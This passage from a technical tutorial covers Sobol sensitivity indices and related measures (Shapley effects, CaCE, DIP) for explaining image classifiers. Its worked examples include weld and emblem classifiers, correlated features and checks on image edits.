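Comparing $A$ with the matrix that takes its colour from $B$ gives an estimate of colour's total index, because corresponding rows differ only in colour. The squared difference between two independent draws of the same quantity averages twice its variance, so half the squared difference between the two predictions, averaged over many rows, estimates the variance that colour causes while position stays fixed. Half the squared difference is 3.54 in this row and would average 1.08 over many rows. Dividing 1.08 by the total variance of 1.27 gives a total index of 0.85.

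To estimate the first-order index of colour, compare the same mixed matrix with $B$. Here only the colour is the same, so half the squared difference averages to the part of the variance that colour does not explain alone. The formulas, which the statistician Michiel Jansen proposed, are

$$\hat T_i = \frac{1}{2N\hat V}\sum_{j=1}^N \left(h(A_j)-h(A^{(i)}_{B,j})\right)^2,\qquad \hat S_i = 1-\frac{1}{2N\hat V}\sum_{j=1}^N \left(h(B_j)-h(A^{(i)}_{B,j})\right)^2$$

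where $j$ is the row and $\hat V$ is the estimated variance of the output. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, tested many formulas for the total index under varied conditions, and Jansen's was among the most accurate.

An analyst who needs only total indices can skip the runs for $B$, which reduces the number of runs to $N(k+1)$, as *A new sample-based algorithms to compute the total sensitivity index* (2017) describes. Adding copies of $B$ that each take one column from $A$ raises the number to $N(2k+2)$ but also gives the index for each pair of variables. Kharyuk and colleagues used this larger design with ten variables and 131,072 base samples, which took almost 2.9 million runs.

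The settings can be taken from a Sobol sequence, also invented by Ilya Sobol, which spreads the points evenly instead of leaving the gaps and clusters of random draws. In *sensobol*, Puy and colleagues recommend such sequences for functions whose behaviour is unknown, although random draws can be more accurate when interactions among many features are important. Small samples can also produce impossible results. A feature's total index can't be smaller than its first-order index, but *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) notes that common estimators can break this rule.

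### From pixels to regions

Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, applied this method to image classifiers by varying regions instead of pixels. They divided a photograph into a grid of 11 by 11 squares and gave each square a setting between 0 and 1. A square is unchanged at 1, has a uniform baseline colour such as black at 0, and is partly faded towards that colour in between. They drew masks of 121 settings from a Sobol sequence, ran the network on the masked photographs, and used Jansen's formula to compute a total index for each square.

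With 32 base samples, one photograph took 32 × 123 = 3,936 runs. The map shows how much of the variation in the class's score involves each region, alone or with others. In a picture of a lynx, the ear tips had a high total index but a low first-order index. According to Fel and colleagues, the ear tips mattered to the network only when an eye was also visible.

The researchers compared their maps with those from two established methods, RISE and Grad-CAM. RISE also hides random parts of the image, but it switches each part fully on or off. It then averages the masks, weighting each by the network's score, and used 8,000 runs per image. Grad-CAM uses the network's internal activations and gradients, so it is fast but requires access to them.

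In the pointing game, a map succeeds if its highest point falls inside the box people drew around the object. In the deletion test, the researchers turned pixels grey in order of importance and tracked the class's score. A lower result is better because it means the score fell sooner.

| Test | Network | Sobol (total) | RISE | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing, VOC photographs | ResNet-50 | 89.6% | 86.4% | 90.4% |
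| Pointing, VOC photographs | VGG-16 | 87.7% | 86.9% | 86.6% |
| Pointing, COCO photographs | ResNet-50 | 57.3% | 54.7% | 57.3% |
| Pointing, COCO photographs | VGG-16 | 54.6% | 50.8% | 54.2% |
| Deletion | ResNet-50V2 | 0.121 | 0.127 | 0.141 |
| Deletion | VGG-16 | 0.109 | 0.121 | 0.118 |
| Deletion | EfficientNet | 0.104 | 0.119 | 0.130 |
| Deletion | MobileNetV2 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.122 |

The Sobol maps beat RISE in every row with half as many runs, and took 6.4 seconds per image instead of 13.2. Their ranking of regions also stabilized in fewer runs. After 1,000 runs, it had a correlation of 0.8 with the ranking after 10,000 runs, compared with 0.65 for RISE.

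The Sobol method's advantage over Grad-CAM is less clear. The two were about equal in the pointing game, and Grad-CAM took 0.015 seconds. Sobol maps did better than Grad-CAM in the deletion test, where lower scores are better, but integrated gradients, which like Grad-CAM uses the network's internals, scored even lower on three of the four networks. The Sobol method is therefore most attractive when the analyst can see only a network's outputs.

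Fel and colleagues also made maps from first-order indices. On ResNet-50V2, these maps scored 0.170 in the deletion test, much worse than the 0.121 for total indices. The researchers take this gap as evidence that interactions between regions are important, but sampling error may explain part of it. Without interactions, the first-order indices of 121 regions would average only 0.8%, and 32 base samples are too few to measure such small shares well.

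A variance has no sign, so a map of total indices doesn't show whether a region raises or lowers the score. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for "dog" may highlight the cat because hiding it raises the network's score for "dog". The researchers tried a signed version, which blacks out each region once and records whether the score rises or falls. On the VOC photographs, the signed version improved the pointing score for VGG-16 from 87.7% to 89.8%, but lowered it for ResNet-50 from 89.6% to 86.7%.

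As with any partition of the input, a region's sensitivity index doesn't separate the effects of the features inside it, such as the paint and the lettering on a truck's door. An analyst can keep the grid but change the edit, for example by having each setting rotate the hue of its square instead of fading it. The sampling scheme and formulas stay the same, and the map then shows where colour affects the prediction.

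### Logits or probabilities

The shares also depend on whether the analyst tracks a logit or a probability, because converting a logit to a probability can create interactions, as in earlier examples. Suppose a two-class classifier has the logit $4a + 4b - 2$, where $a$ and $b$ are parts of an image, each present (1) or absent (0) with equal chance. Each part explains 50% of the variance of the logit. For the probability, each part explains 39% of the variance on its own, and their interaction explains 21%.

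The logit is therefore usually better for studying how a network combines features, but it can give weight to changes that have no practical effect. It rises by 4.6 when a probability goes from 0.9999 to 0.999999, as much as when the probability goes from 0.5 to 0.99. If the network is very confident about most of the images, the logit's variance may mainly reflect differences that never alter a decision. A factory that rejects every part with a probability below 0.9 may care more about the shares for the probability. Even those shares can mislead if the probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, because variance is a poor summary of a distribution with two peaks.

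With more than two classes, researchers use "logit" for two different quantities. Fel and colleagues use the network's raw score for one class. Bahr and colleagues convert the probability of a class with the formula $\log(P/(1-P))$, which compares that class's score with the scores of all the other classes. If a brighter image raises all the raw scores by 2, the converted logit does not change, so it is the safer choice for studying which class the network prefers. It also works for networks that output only probabilities, such as the BMW emblem classifier.

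### Polynomial chaos

When images are costly to make, an analyst can fit a surrogate model to a small number of runs and compute the indices from that. Bahr and colleagues used a type known as polynomial chaos, which Le Gratiet, Marelli and Sudret (2016), in *Metamodel-based sensitivity analysis*, explain in detail. It approximates the output by a weighted sum of polynomials:

$$h(s) \approx \sum_{\alpha} y_\alpha \Psi_\alpha(s)$$

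Each $\Psi_\alpha$ is a product of polynomials in single features, and $\alpha$ lists their degrees. With three features, $\alpha = (2,0,1)$ stands for a second-degree polynomial in the first feature times a first-degree polynomial in the third. The analyst picks polynomials that are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1 under the chosen distribution of settings. Legendre polynomials suit uniform distributions, and Jacobi polynomials suit Beta distributions, a flexible family on a limited range.

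The variance of the surrogate is then the sum of the squared weights, leaving out the constant. To find the share of a feature or an interaction, add up the squared weights of the terms that contain exactly those features, and divide by the total. For $h = 2c + 3cp$, the first-degree polynomial is $\psi(x) = \sqrt{12}\,(x - \tfrac12)$, and the expansion is

$$h = 1.75 + 1.010\,\psi(c) + 0.433\,\psi(p) + 0.25\,\psi(c)\,\psi(p)$$

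Squaring the last three weights gives 1.021, 0.188 and 0.063, the same variances as before, without any further sampling.

For a real network, the analyst finds the weights by least squares, which minimises the squared difference between the surrogate and the network's outputs. With $k$ features and polynomials up to total degree $d$, the number of weights is

$$\binom{k+d}{d} = \frac{(k+d)!}{k!\,d!}$$

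Le Gratiet and colleagues use two to three runs per weight as a rule of thumb. A polynomial of degree 4 in three features has 35 weights, so about 70 to 105 images would be enough. With ten features, the same degree gives 1,001 weights, and 15 features at degree 5 give 15,504. For larger problems, sparse methods keep only the terms that matter.

The analyst also needs to test the surrogate on images that were not used to fit it. If there are almost as many weights as images, the surrogate can match the images it was fitted to nearly perfectly and still predict new ones badly. Le Gratiet and colleagues recommend leaving out one image at a time, fitting the surrogate to the rest, and measuring the error on the omitted image. With least squares, a formula gives the same errors from a single fit.

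### The weld classifier in full

Bahr and colleagues trained their weld classifier on 26,666 images and added no rotated, tilted or brightened copies. They drew the 1,000 combinations of brightness, rotation and tilt from Beta distributions by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each range into equally likely slices and draws one value from each. They then fitted Jacobi polynomials up to degree 4 to the logits. The fit has 35 weights, so the 1,000 images provide almost 29 per weight, far more than the rule of thumb requires.

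| Part | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Brightness alone | 0.171 |
| Rotation alone | 0.110 |
| Tilt alone | 0.370 |
| Brightness and rotation | 0.030 |
| Brightness and tilt | 0.162 |
| Rotation and tilt | 0.096 |
| All three | 0.061 |

Bahr and colleagues do not list total indices in the usual sense, but readers can calculate them from these shares. The total is 0.171 + 0.030 + 0.162 + 0.061 = 0.424 for brightness, 0.297 for rotation, and 0.689 for tilt. Tilt ranks first and rotation last by either index, but brightness looks much more important when its interactions are included.

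Holding tilt steady would reduce the variance of the logit by 37% on average. Holding both brightness and rotation steady would still leave 69% of it. If we group rotation and tilt as "camera angle", the group's total index is 0.829, the share of the variance not due to brightness alone. The total indices of the three individual features add up to 1.41, the exact mean dimension. This is slightly above the earlier estimate of 1.35, which assumed that features interact only in pairs.

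The paper's text gives 0.03 as the influence of brightness alone and of rotation alone, but the table gives 0.03 as the share of their interaction. The table is almost certainly right, because its seven shares add up to exactly 1. They would add up to only 0.779 if brightness and rotation each had a share of 0.03.

Some of the interaction follows from the range chosen for brightness. The brightness factor could fall to 0, which makes the picture black, and tilting or rotating a black picture has no effect. At normal brightness, tilt has a large effect, so the effect of tilt has to depend on brightness, whatever the network has learned. Starting the range at, say, 0.5 would show how much of the 0.162 for brightness and tilt remains when the weld is still visible to a camera.

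### The emblem classifier

The BMW classifier distinguishes three types of emblem and has a fourth class for anything else. For their 100 photographs, Bahr and colleagues set the lamp to between 0 and 7,000 lux and turned the emblem to any angle. Brightness alone accounted for 0.229 of the variation in predictions, rotation alone for 0.368, and their interaction for 0.403. The total indices, which include the interaction, are 0.632 for brightness and 0.771 for rotation.

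The ranking is less certain here than for the weld, because the interaction's share exceeds rotation's own by only 0.035, while the surrogate's relative error was 0.23. The larger error may be partly due to the small number of photographs. The researchers allowed polynomial degrees up to 6 and 5 for the two features, which gives as many as 42 weights, or 2.4 photographs per weight. The choice of polynomials may also contribute to the error. Rotations of −180 and 180 degrees put the emblem in the same position, but a polynomial need not have the same value at both. Trigonometric functions, which Panin also analyses as surrogates, would repeat after a full turn.

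The range of light levels matters here too, because in complete darkness (0 lux) the emblem's angle can't affect the photograph. Still, a photograph taken under a dim lamp includes real shadows, reflections and camera noise that can't be reproduced by multiplying the pixels of an existing picture by a factor.

### From one photograph to many

The weld shares describe the network's response to changes in one photograph. Another weld might have a reflection that makes brightness more important, or a long straight seam that makes rotation more so. Bahr and colleagues' 1,000 runs would have been enough for about ten photographs with 100 runs each, by the rule of thumb, so using a single photograph didn't save them much work.

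The simplest way to summarise many photographs is to compute the indices for each one and average them. This gives every photograph the same weight, including those for which the output hardly changes. The alternative is an aggregated index, which *Performing global sensitivity analysis on simulations of a continuous-time Markov chain model* (2022) describes for models with several outputs. If we treat the network's output for photograph $m$ as one of those outputs, with variance $V^{(m)}$, the index is

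$$S_i^{\text{agg}} = \frac{\sum_m V^{(m)} S_i^{(m)}}{\sum_m V^{(m)}}$$

Suppose the logit has a variance of 9 for one photograph, of which colour explains 80%, and a variance of 1 for another, of which colour explains 20%. The plain average of these percentages, 50%, describes a typical photograph, while the aggregated index, 74%, is colour's share of the total variance. *Sensitivity analysis for multidimensional and functional outputs* (2013) argues for condensed indices because a long list of separate ones is hard to interpret and takes a lot of computation to estimate. Plotting the separate values is still useful, since an average of 50% could come from two very different groups of photographs.

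A third approach makes the choice of photograph one of the random inputs. Kharyuk and colleagues did something similar by adding the image's class as a variable, alongside edits such as blurring, rotating and erasing a rectangle. The class's first-order index grew towards the last layers, as one would expect, because the score for "screen", for example, depends mostly on whether the picture shows a screen. The edits therefore had small shares. In AlexNet, an early convolutional network, erasing had its largest first-order index for the "screen" score, and even that was only 0.06. An edit with a small share in this design can still have a large effect on the score for a given photograph.

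The same study shows why it matters how the photographs enter the sample. Kharyuk and colleagues also varied the order of the edits at random, because rotating a picture and then erasing a rectangle gives a different result from erasing first. The order had a low first-order index but a high total index, which they attribute to interactions. Differences between photographs could also explain the high total index, because the list of variables includes the class but not the individual photograph within it. If the photograph changed between two runs that were supposed to differ only in the order of edits, the total index would include the effect of that change. To prevent this, an analyst can use the same photograph for matching rows of $A$, $B$ and the mixed matrices, or give the photograph its own column.

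### When a surrogate is worth its error

*Certified metamodels for sensitivity indices estimation* (2011) distinguishes two errors in sensitivity indices computed from a surrogate. Sampling error comes from estimating the indices with a limited number of draws, and surrogate error comes from replacing the original model. Polynomial chaos avoids sampling error when computing the indices, because it calculates them exactly from its weights. Running the surrogate more often doesn't reduce the surrogate error that remains.

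The surrogate doesn't have to be very accurate. *Global sensitivity analysis of rare event probabilities* (2021) reports that polynomial chaos surrogates of modest accuracy often give reliable Sobol indices. The error only has to be small compared with the differences between the features' shares of the variation. In the weld study, tilt's first-order index is 0.2 higher than that of brightness, so a relative error of 0.057 is unlikely to change which feature comes first.

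Panin proves that the error can shrink quickly as the sample grows if the function is smooth, has few inputs and contains no random noise. Edited and rendered images usually meet the last condition, because the same settings always give the same picture. Photographs from a test rig don't, because the lamp flickers and the camera adds noise. Smoothness depends on the network and the feature. If the logit drops sharply at a certain angle, a fourth-degree polynomial will turn the drop into a gentle slope. Polynomials also work poorly for features without a natural order, such as a choice among 64 backgrounds.

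The surrogate was convenient but hardly necessary for the weld. Rotating and brightening a photograph takes very little time, so the researchers could have run the network on 5,000 images and estimated the indices directly. The surrogate made the emblem analysis possible, because with 100 photographs and two features, the direct scheme would have had only 25 base samples, and someone would have had to reproduce each lamp setting exactly while changing the angle. A surrogate can use any well-spread set of photographs with recorded settings.

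## When features occur together in the data

Many features occur together in real photographs, such as bicycles with cars and ships with water. Sobol indices, however, assume that features vary independently. The analyst can vary them independently anyway, which shows what the network responds to but creates unusual images, such as a ship on a motorway. Alternatively, the analyst can sample the features together, as they occur in the data. This keeps the images realistic, but a feature can then be rated as important even though changing it has no effect on the network's output.

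### A network that reads only colour

Suppose a network's output is $Y = c$, where $c$ is a truck's colour. The truck's position $p$ has a correlation of 0.9 with its colour, perhaps because most of the blue trucks in the data are on the left. Both features are Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

Moving the truck without repainting it doesn't change the output, so the network doesn't rely on position. If the analyst sets the two features independently, the Sobol indices are likewise 1 for colour and 0 for position.

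If the analyst instead keeps the link between position and colour, the best guess of the colour from the position is $0.9p$, which has a variance of 0.81. Position therefore explains 81% of the output's variance, so its first-order index is 0.81. Colour's index is 1, so the two indices add up to 1.81, or 181% of the variance.

Correlation also lowers colour's total index. Fixing the position leaves only 19% of the variance in colour, so the total index is 0.19. This is well below colour's first-order index, which cannot happen when features are independent. With a perfect correlation, the total index would be 0, even though the network's output depends only on colour. A low total index is therefore poor evidence that a network doesn't use a feature if the analyst sampled correlated features.

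Setting features independently also has a drawback, because it can produce images unlike the training data. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots two correlated features, and many of the independently drawn points lie far from the data used for training. In the colour example, $c - p$ has a standard deviation of 0.45 in the data. It is more than three standard deviations from its average in fewer than 1 in 300 real images, but in about a third of the independently drawn ones. The network has to extrapolate for these. Keeping both features between −0.5 and 0.5 ensures that no image is more than 2.3 standard deviations from the average, but the result then covers only a small range of colours.

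When there are more than two features, an analyst can set one independently of the others without changing how the others occur together, as Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) point out in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. For example, an analyst who repaints a truck can still take its position and background from the same real photograph.

### What happens when the bars are repainted

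Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, tested how much the choice matters for image classifiers. They define the causal effect of a concept $C$, such as "green", as

$$\text{CaCE} = E[f \mid do(C=1)] - E[f \mid do(C=0)]$$

The symbol $do$ means that someone sets the concept without changing the rest of the image. The usual alternative is to compare the average output for images that already have the concept with the average for those that don't.

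The simplest images each contain one bar. The class is the bar's direction, horizontal or vertical, and the concept is its colour, red or green. In one training set, 90% of the horizontal bars were red, but only 10% of the vertical ones were. Repainting a bar did not change the network's prediction, which showed that the network had learned to ignore colour despite this correlation. TCAV, the concept-direction method, still gave colour the highest possible score, 1.0.

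The researchers then trained networks on other mixtures:

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | Effect of repainting | Difference without repainting | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

The difference without repainting comes mostly from the correlation between colour and direction in the data. If the two directions are equally common, 60% of the red bars in the first row are horizontal, compared with 40% of the green ones. A perfect classifier that ignores colour would therefore show a difference of 0.20, almost exactly the measured difference. TCAV scores are on a different scale, but a score of 0.76 for an unused feature is still misleading.

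When no one can repaint the object directly, Goyal and colleagues use a generative model that takes the class and the concept as labels. They either generate two images from the same random code, one with the concept and one without, or encode a real image and regenerate it with the concept switched. For the bars in the second row, generating both images gave an effect of 0.59, close to the true 0.58, but encoding a real image gave only 0.30. In a harder test, they pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers. With the object in 99% of the bathrooms and 1% of the showers, the true effect was 0.69. Generating both images gave 0.65, and encoding a real image gave 0.35.

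The generator learns from the same images as the classifier, with the same correlated features, so it may change other features along with the concept. Goyal and colleagues expect their method to reduce this problem but not eliminate it. CaCE also averages signed differences, so positive and negative effects can cancel, as they can in the plain mean of the Morris method.

### Shapley effects

An analyst who keeps the features linked needs a way to divide the variance that several of them explain. Shapley effects do this with a rule from game theory, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the earnings of a group. Art Owen applied it to sensitivity analysis in 2014. The calculation has three steps:

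1. For each set of features $A$, find the share of the output variance that knowing those features explains, $v(A) = \mathrm{Var}(E[h \mid s_A])/\mathrm{Var}(h)$.
2. Put the features in some order, add them one at a time, and record how much each raises the explained share.
3. Do this for every possible order, and average the increases for each feature.

For the network that reads only colour, there are two orders:

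| Order | Credit to colour | Credit to position |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, then position | 1 | 0 |
| Position, then colour | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.595 | 0.405 |

As a formula for $k$ features, the Shapley effect of feature $i$ is

$$Sh_i = \frac{1}{k!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(B_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(B_i^\pi)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is an order and $B_i^\pi$ contains the features that come before $i$ in it. Shapley effects are never negative and always add up to 1. If the features are independent, each receives its first-order index plus an equal share of its interactions.

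Iooss and Prieur (2017) published the general version of the colour example in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*. For the model $Y = X_1$ and a second Gaussian input $X_2$ that has correlation $\rho$ with $X_1$, the Shapley effects of $X_1$ and $X_2$ are $1 - \rho^2/2$ and $\rho^2/2$. An input that does not appear in the model can therefore receive almost half the variance. They also note that Sobol indices can reveal such an input, because its first-order index is positive but its total index is zero.

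In *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022) call this result "Shapley's joke" and propose an alternative that assigns zero importance to inputs the network doesn't use. With two features, each receives its total index plus a share of the remaining variance proportional to that index. In the colour example, the total indices are 0.19 and 0, so the remaining 0.81 all goes to colour. The two methods also differ when the network uses both features. For $h = 3c + p$ with the same correlation, colour and position have Shapley effects of 55% and 45%, but proportional marginal effects of 90% and 10%.

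Herin and colleagues recommend computing both Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects. A feature with a positive Shapley effect but a proportional marginal effect of zero matters only through its correlation with other features. *Beyond Pixels* claims that MoSIP can also detect when a feature's importance is due to correlation.

Shapley effects can take a lot of computation. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) describes a sampling method that needs $N + k!\,(k-1)N_vN_p$ model runs for $k$ features. $N$ is the size of an initial sample, $N_v$ is the number of settings drawn for the known features, and $N_p$ is the number of draws of the other features per setting. With 1,000 settings and three draws each, four features take about 216,000 runs and ten take about 98 billion. Using a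 random sample of the $k!$ feature orders instead of all of them makes larger problems feasible.

This method also requires a model of how the features occur together, because the analyst has to draw values for some features given the values of others. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe an alternative that uses an existing sample and treats cases with similar values as if those values were equal. An analyst could apply it to ordinary photographs with measured colours and positions, without building a function that turns features into images.

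A classifier with many classes needs a separate analysis for each score. *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua et al., 2026) proved that no rule can combine the outputs and still satisfy all of Shapley's conditions.

### Adding covariances to the Sobol indices

Another approach extends the Sobol decomposition itself. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, still write the output as a constant, a term for each feature and terms for their interactions. An interaction term must be uncorrelated with the terms for the features in it, but the terms for colour and position may now be correlated with each other. With two features, colour's index is

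$$S_c = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(h_c) + \mathrm{Cov}(h_c, h_p)}{V}$$

The indices add up to 1. If the features are independent, the covariance is zero and the formula gives the ordinary Sobol index. For $Y = c$, the term for position is zero, so colour's index is 1 and position's is 0, as with independent settings.

The indices are harder to interpret when the network uses both features. For example, if $h = 2c - p$ and the correlation is again 0.9, the two terms have variances of 4 and 1 and a covariance of −1.8, so the output has a variance of 4 + 1 − 3.6 = 1.4. Colour's index is 2.2/1.4, or 157%, and position's is −0.8/1.4, or −57%. Position's index is negative because position mostly cancels the variation due to colour. *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* (2013) acknowledges that such values have no obvious interpretation. The Shapley effects for the same function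 are 70% for colour and 30% for position.

The proof by Chastaing and colleagues also requires that no combination of settings be much rarer than it would be if the features were independent. This rules out data in which, for example, blue trucks never appear on the right. Strictly, it also rules out correlated Gaussian features, because extreme mismatches between them can be arbitrarily rarer than they would be under independence.

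### Explaining the model or the data

Researchers disagree about whether to intervene or to condition, mostly when discussing Shapley values for single predictions. These values, which the SHAP method uses, divide the difference between one output and the average output among the features, whereas Shapley effects divide the output's variance.

Janzing and colleagues argue for intervention with a small example. Two binary features are always equal, each value is equally likely, and the program returns the first feature. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. Conditioning attributes 0.25 of this to each feature, while intervention attributes all 0.5 to the first. They reason that a program's inputs cause its output however the features are causally related in the world, so the right test is to change the inputs. This argument suits image features well, because the settings of a feature-to-image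 function are inputs that someone can change.

Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite position for risk management, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). They object that intervention tests a model on combinations of features that never occur, which can make highly correlated features look implausibly important. The objection is serious if a network behaves erratically on unusual images.

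Analysts sometimes want to credit a feature that the model doesn't use. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of redlining, in which lenders discriminate by neighbourhood. A model that doesn't use an applicant's race may still produce different results by race because it uses a correlated feature. Conditioning on race can reveal this, whereas changing race alone would not affect the output.

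*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compared interventional and conditional values on two problems. For loan applicants who wanted to change a model's prediction, interventional values were the better guide. For a biological data set, the aim was to find the features that affected the outcome. With a sparse model, which tends to keep only one of several correlated features, conditional values found more of these features. But interventional values also did better when the model spread its weight over correlated features. The better choice therefore depends on the analyst's purpose and on how the model was trained.

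*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third option for cases where one feature causes another. For example, lowering a lamp changes the light on a truck and lengthens its shadow. The method measures the total effect and divides it into a direct part and a part that acts through other features. It requires a diagram of which features cause which, but a renderer already contains that information for lamps and shadows.

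Intervention is usually better for auditing what a classifier relies on. Conditioning is more useful for predicting how the output will vary among real images, or for finding groups that the classifier treats differently.

### Disentangled Feature Importance

Some researchers deliberately give credit to every feature that carries the same information. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, do so by replacing the correlated features with independent variables:

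1. Transform the features into the same number of independent variables, changing the values as little as possible.
2. Measure how much of the output variance involves each new variable, as a total Sobol index does.
3. Pass this importance back to the original features, in proportion to the square of how much each feature changes with the new variable.

In the colour example, the transformation gives

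$$c = 0.847z_1 + 0.531z_2, \qquad p = 0.531z_1 + 0.847z_2$$

Because the output equals $c$, the importance of $z_1$ is $0.847^2 = 0.718$ and that of $z_2$ is $0.531^2 = 0.282$. Colour then receives $0.718^2 + 0.282^2 = 0.595$, and position receives $2 \times 0.718 \times 0.282 = 0.405$. These values equal the Shapley effects, so this method also assigns importance to a feature that the network does not use.

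Du and colleagues compared disentangled importance with other measures in simulations with 2,000 samples, each repeated 100 times. In one simulation, the outcome was $5X_1$ plus noise, and $X_2$ had a correlation of 0.8 with $X_1$. A common alternative, which removes one feature and refits the model, should assign $X_1$ only 9 of the signal's variance of 25, because $X_2$ contains most of the same information. Disentangled importance and Shapley values both assigned $X_1$ at least 16, and both assigned $X_2$ some importance.

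For an outcome that depended equally on the cosines of two correlated features, the disentangled scores added up to roughly the variance of the signal, but the Shapley values were much too low. Exact Shapley values always add up to that variance, so the shortfall probably came from how the researchers estimated them. In a simulation with interactions, disentangled importance ranked the features in the order given by its own formula, although the estimates were slightly low. This shows that the estimation works, but it doesn't test whether the formula measures the right thing.

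In the last simulation, the outcome depended only on $X_1$, and $X_2$ was $3X_1^2$ plus noise. Disentangled importance was again above zero for $X_2$. Du and colleagues consider this potentially useful because $X_2$ helps predict the size of $X_1$. However, a positive score for $X_2$ would be an error in a measure of reliance.

The scores also depend on the chosen transformation, and they can add up to more than the total variance when the new variables interact. Du and colleagues designed the method to study how features predict an outcome in the data, so an analyst studying a network would use the network's output as the outcome. The method's main practical advantage is speed, since it was much faster than sampling Shapley values.

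### Separating interaction from dependence

Interaction lets two features explain more together than they do separately, but if they carry the same information, they explain less. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, show that these effects can hide each other. Their example is

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + \sqrt{6}\,X_1X_2$$

where both features are Gaussian with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Each feature alone explains 50% of the variance, and together they explain all of it. The same is true of $Y = X_1 + X_2$ with independent features, which has no interaction at all. Shapley effects are 50% for each feature in both cases, so they cannot tell the two apart.

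The method of König and colleagues, called DIP, starts from the difference between the joint share and the two separate shares:

$$v(c,p) - v(c) - v(p) = \text{interaction} - \text{dependence}$$

To separate the two parts, the analyst fits the best additive model, which sums a function of one feature and a function of the other. The remainder is the pure interaction, and its share of the total variance is the first part. The second part follows by subtraction. In the example above, interaction and dependence are each about 26% of the variance, so they cancel. For the network that reads only colour, the difference is 1 − 1 − 0.81 = −0.81. The additive model fits perfectly, so the interaction is 0 and the dependence is 0.81.

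König and colleagues also applied DIP to house prices. Longitude and latitude were of limited use separately but highly predictive together with the other features, because they give the exact location. Closeness to the ocean was useful alone, but longitude and latitude could replace it. A single importance score for each feature would not have shown this difference. Like disentangled importance, DIP describes the data unless the analyst replaces the outcome with the network's output.

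### Which measure answers which question

The table gives the results for the network that reads only colour.

| Question | Measure | Colour | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does changing this feature alone change the output? | Sobol indices with independent settings, or CaCE for a feature that is present or absent | 1 | 0 |
| How well does this feature alone predict the output in real images? | First-order index with linked features | 1 | 0.81 |
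| What does this feature add once the others are known? | Total index with linked features | 0.19 | 0 |
| How much of the variance should each feature receive if correlated features share credit? | Shapley effects or disentangled importance | 0.595 | 0.405 |
| How much should each receive if absent features get nothing? | Proportional marginal effects | 1 | 0 |
| How much does each feature's own term contribute, including its covariance with the others? | Covariance-based Sobol indices | 1 | 0 |
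| Do the features explain more or less together, and why? | DIP | Interaction 0 | Dependence 0.81 |

The DIP values in the last row describe the pair, not the individual features.

An analyst who can edit the images should usually start by setting the features independently of one another, then check whether colour has a similar effect in common and rare combinations. If repainting a truck blue changes the output only in scenes where real photographs never show blue trucks, the network's reliance on colour may matter little in practice. If the images can't be edited, measures based on real photographs can show which features are correlated with the output, but other evidence is needed to show which of them the network uses.

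## How to test whether the result is right

A sensitivity analysis produces numbers even when the edits are faulty or the sample is too small. Before trusting the numbers, an analyst should check the edits, the sample, the averages, the list of features and the interpretation. The strongest check is to run the whole analysis on a network that has been shown to rely on a particular feature.

### The edit changes more than its target

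A hue shift can also change an image's brightness. Measuring the other features before and after the edit can reveal such side effects. For a repainted truck, these features include brightness, contrast, sharpness and outline, and the pixels outside the truck should not change. This check matters most for edits from a generative model, such as those in Detect. Burgert and colleagues made such measurements for the edits described in the next section.

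Suppose shifting the truck's hue lowers the logit by 0.8 but also darkens the truck by 0.1. The analyst can darken the original truck by 0.1 without changing its hue. If this lowers the logit by 0.7, hue accounts for only about 0.1 of the fall, assuming the two effects are additive. An even better test is to correct the edit so that brightness stays constant, then repeat the analysis.

Nobody can measure every other feature an edit might change, so it helps to repeat the analysis with a different kind of edit. A hue formula can lose detail in the highlights, and a renderer can make paint look artificial, but the two methods rarely have the same side effects. If the network seems to rely on colour to a similar degree with both methods, a side effect is unlikely to explain the result.

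Different image edits can give quite different answers. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks depended more on an object or on its surroundings. They removed small patches of the image in one test and added noise to the object or the surroundings in another. On 4,375 photographs, the two tests disagreed in 20.5% to 40.5% of cases, depending on the network and how they scored the patches. The true answers are unknown, so the comparison cannot show which test was right.

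### The network reacts to the editing

A network may respond to a seam, a blurred edge or a compression trace instead of the feature. To check, apply the same processing without changing the feature, and see whether the output moves:

- For a hue formula, rotate the hue by a full turn, which restores the original colours.
- For cutting and pasting, cut out the truck and paste it back in the same place.
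- For a generative model, encode the photograph and regenerate it with the same settings.
- For any edit, save the edited and unedited images in the same file format.

If this control changes the logit by 0.4 and the real edit changes it by 0.5, the analysis provides little evidence that the network relies on the feature.

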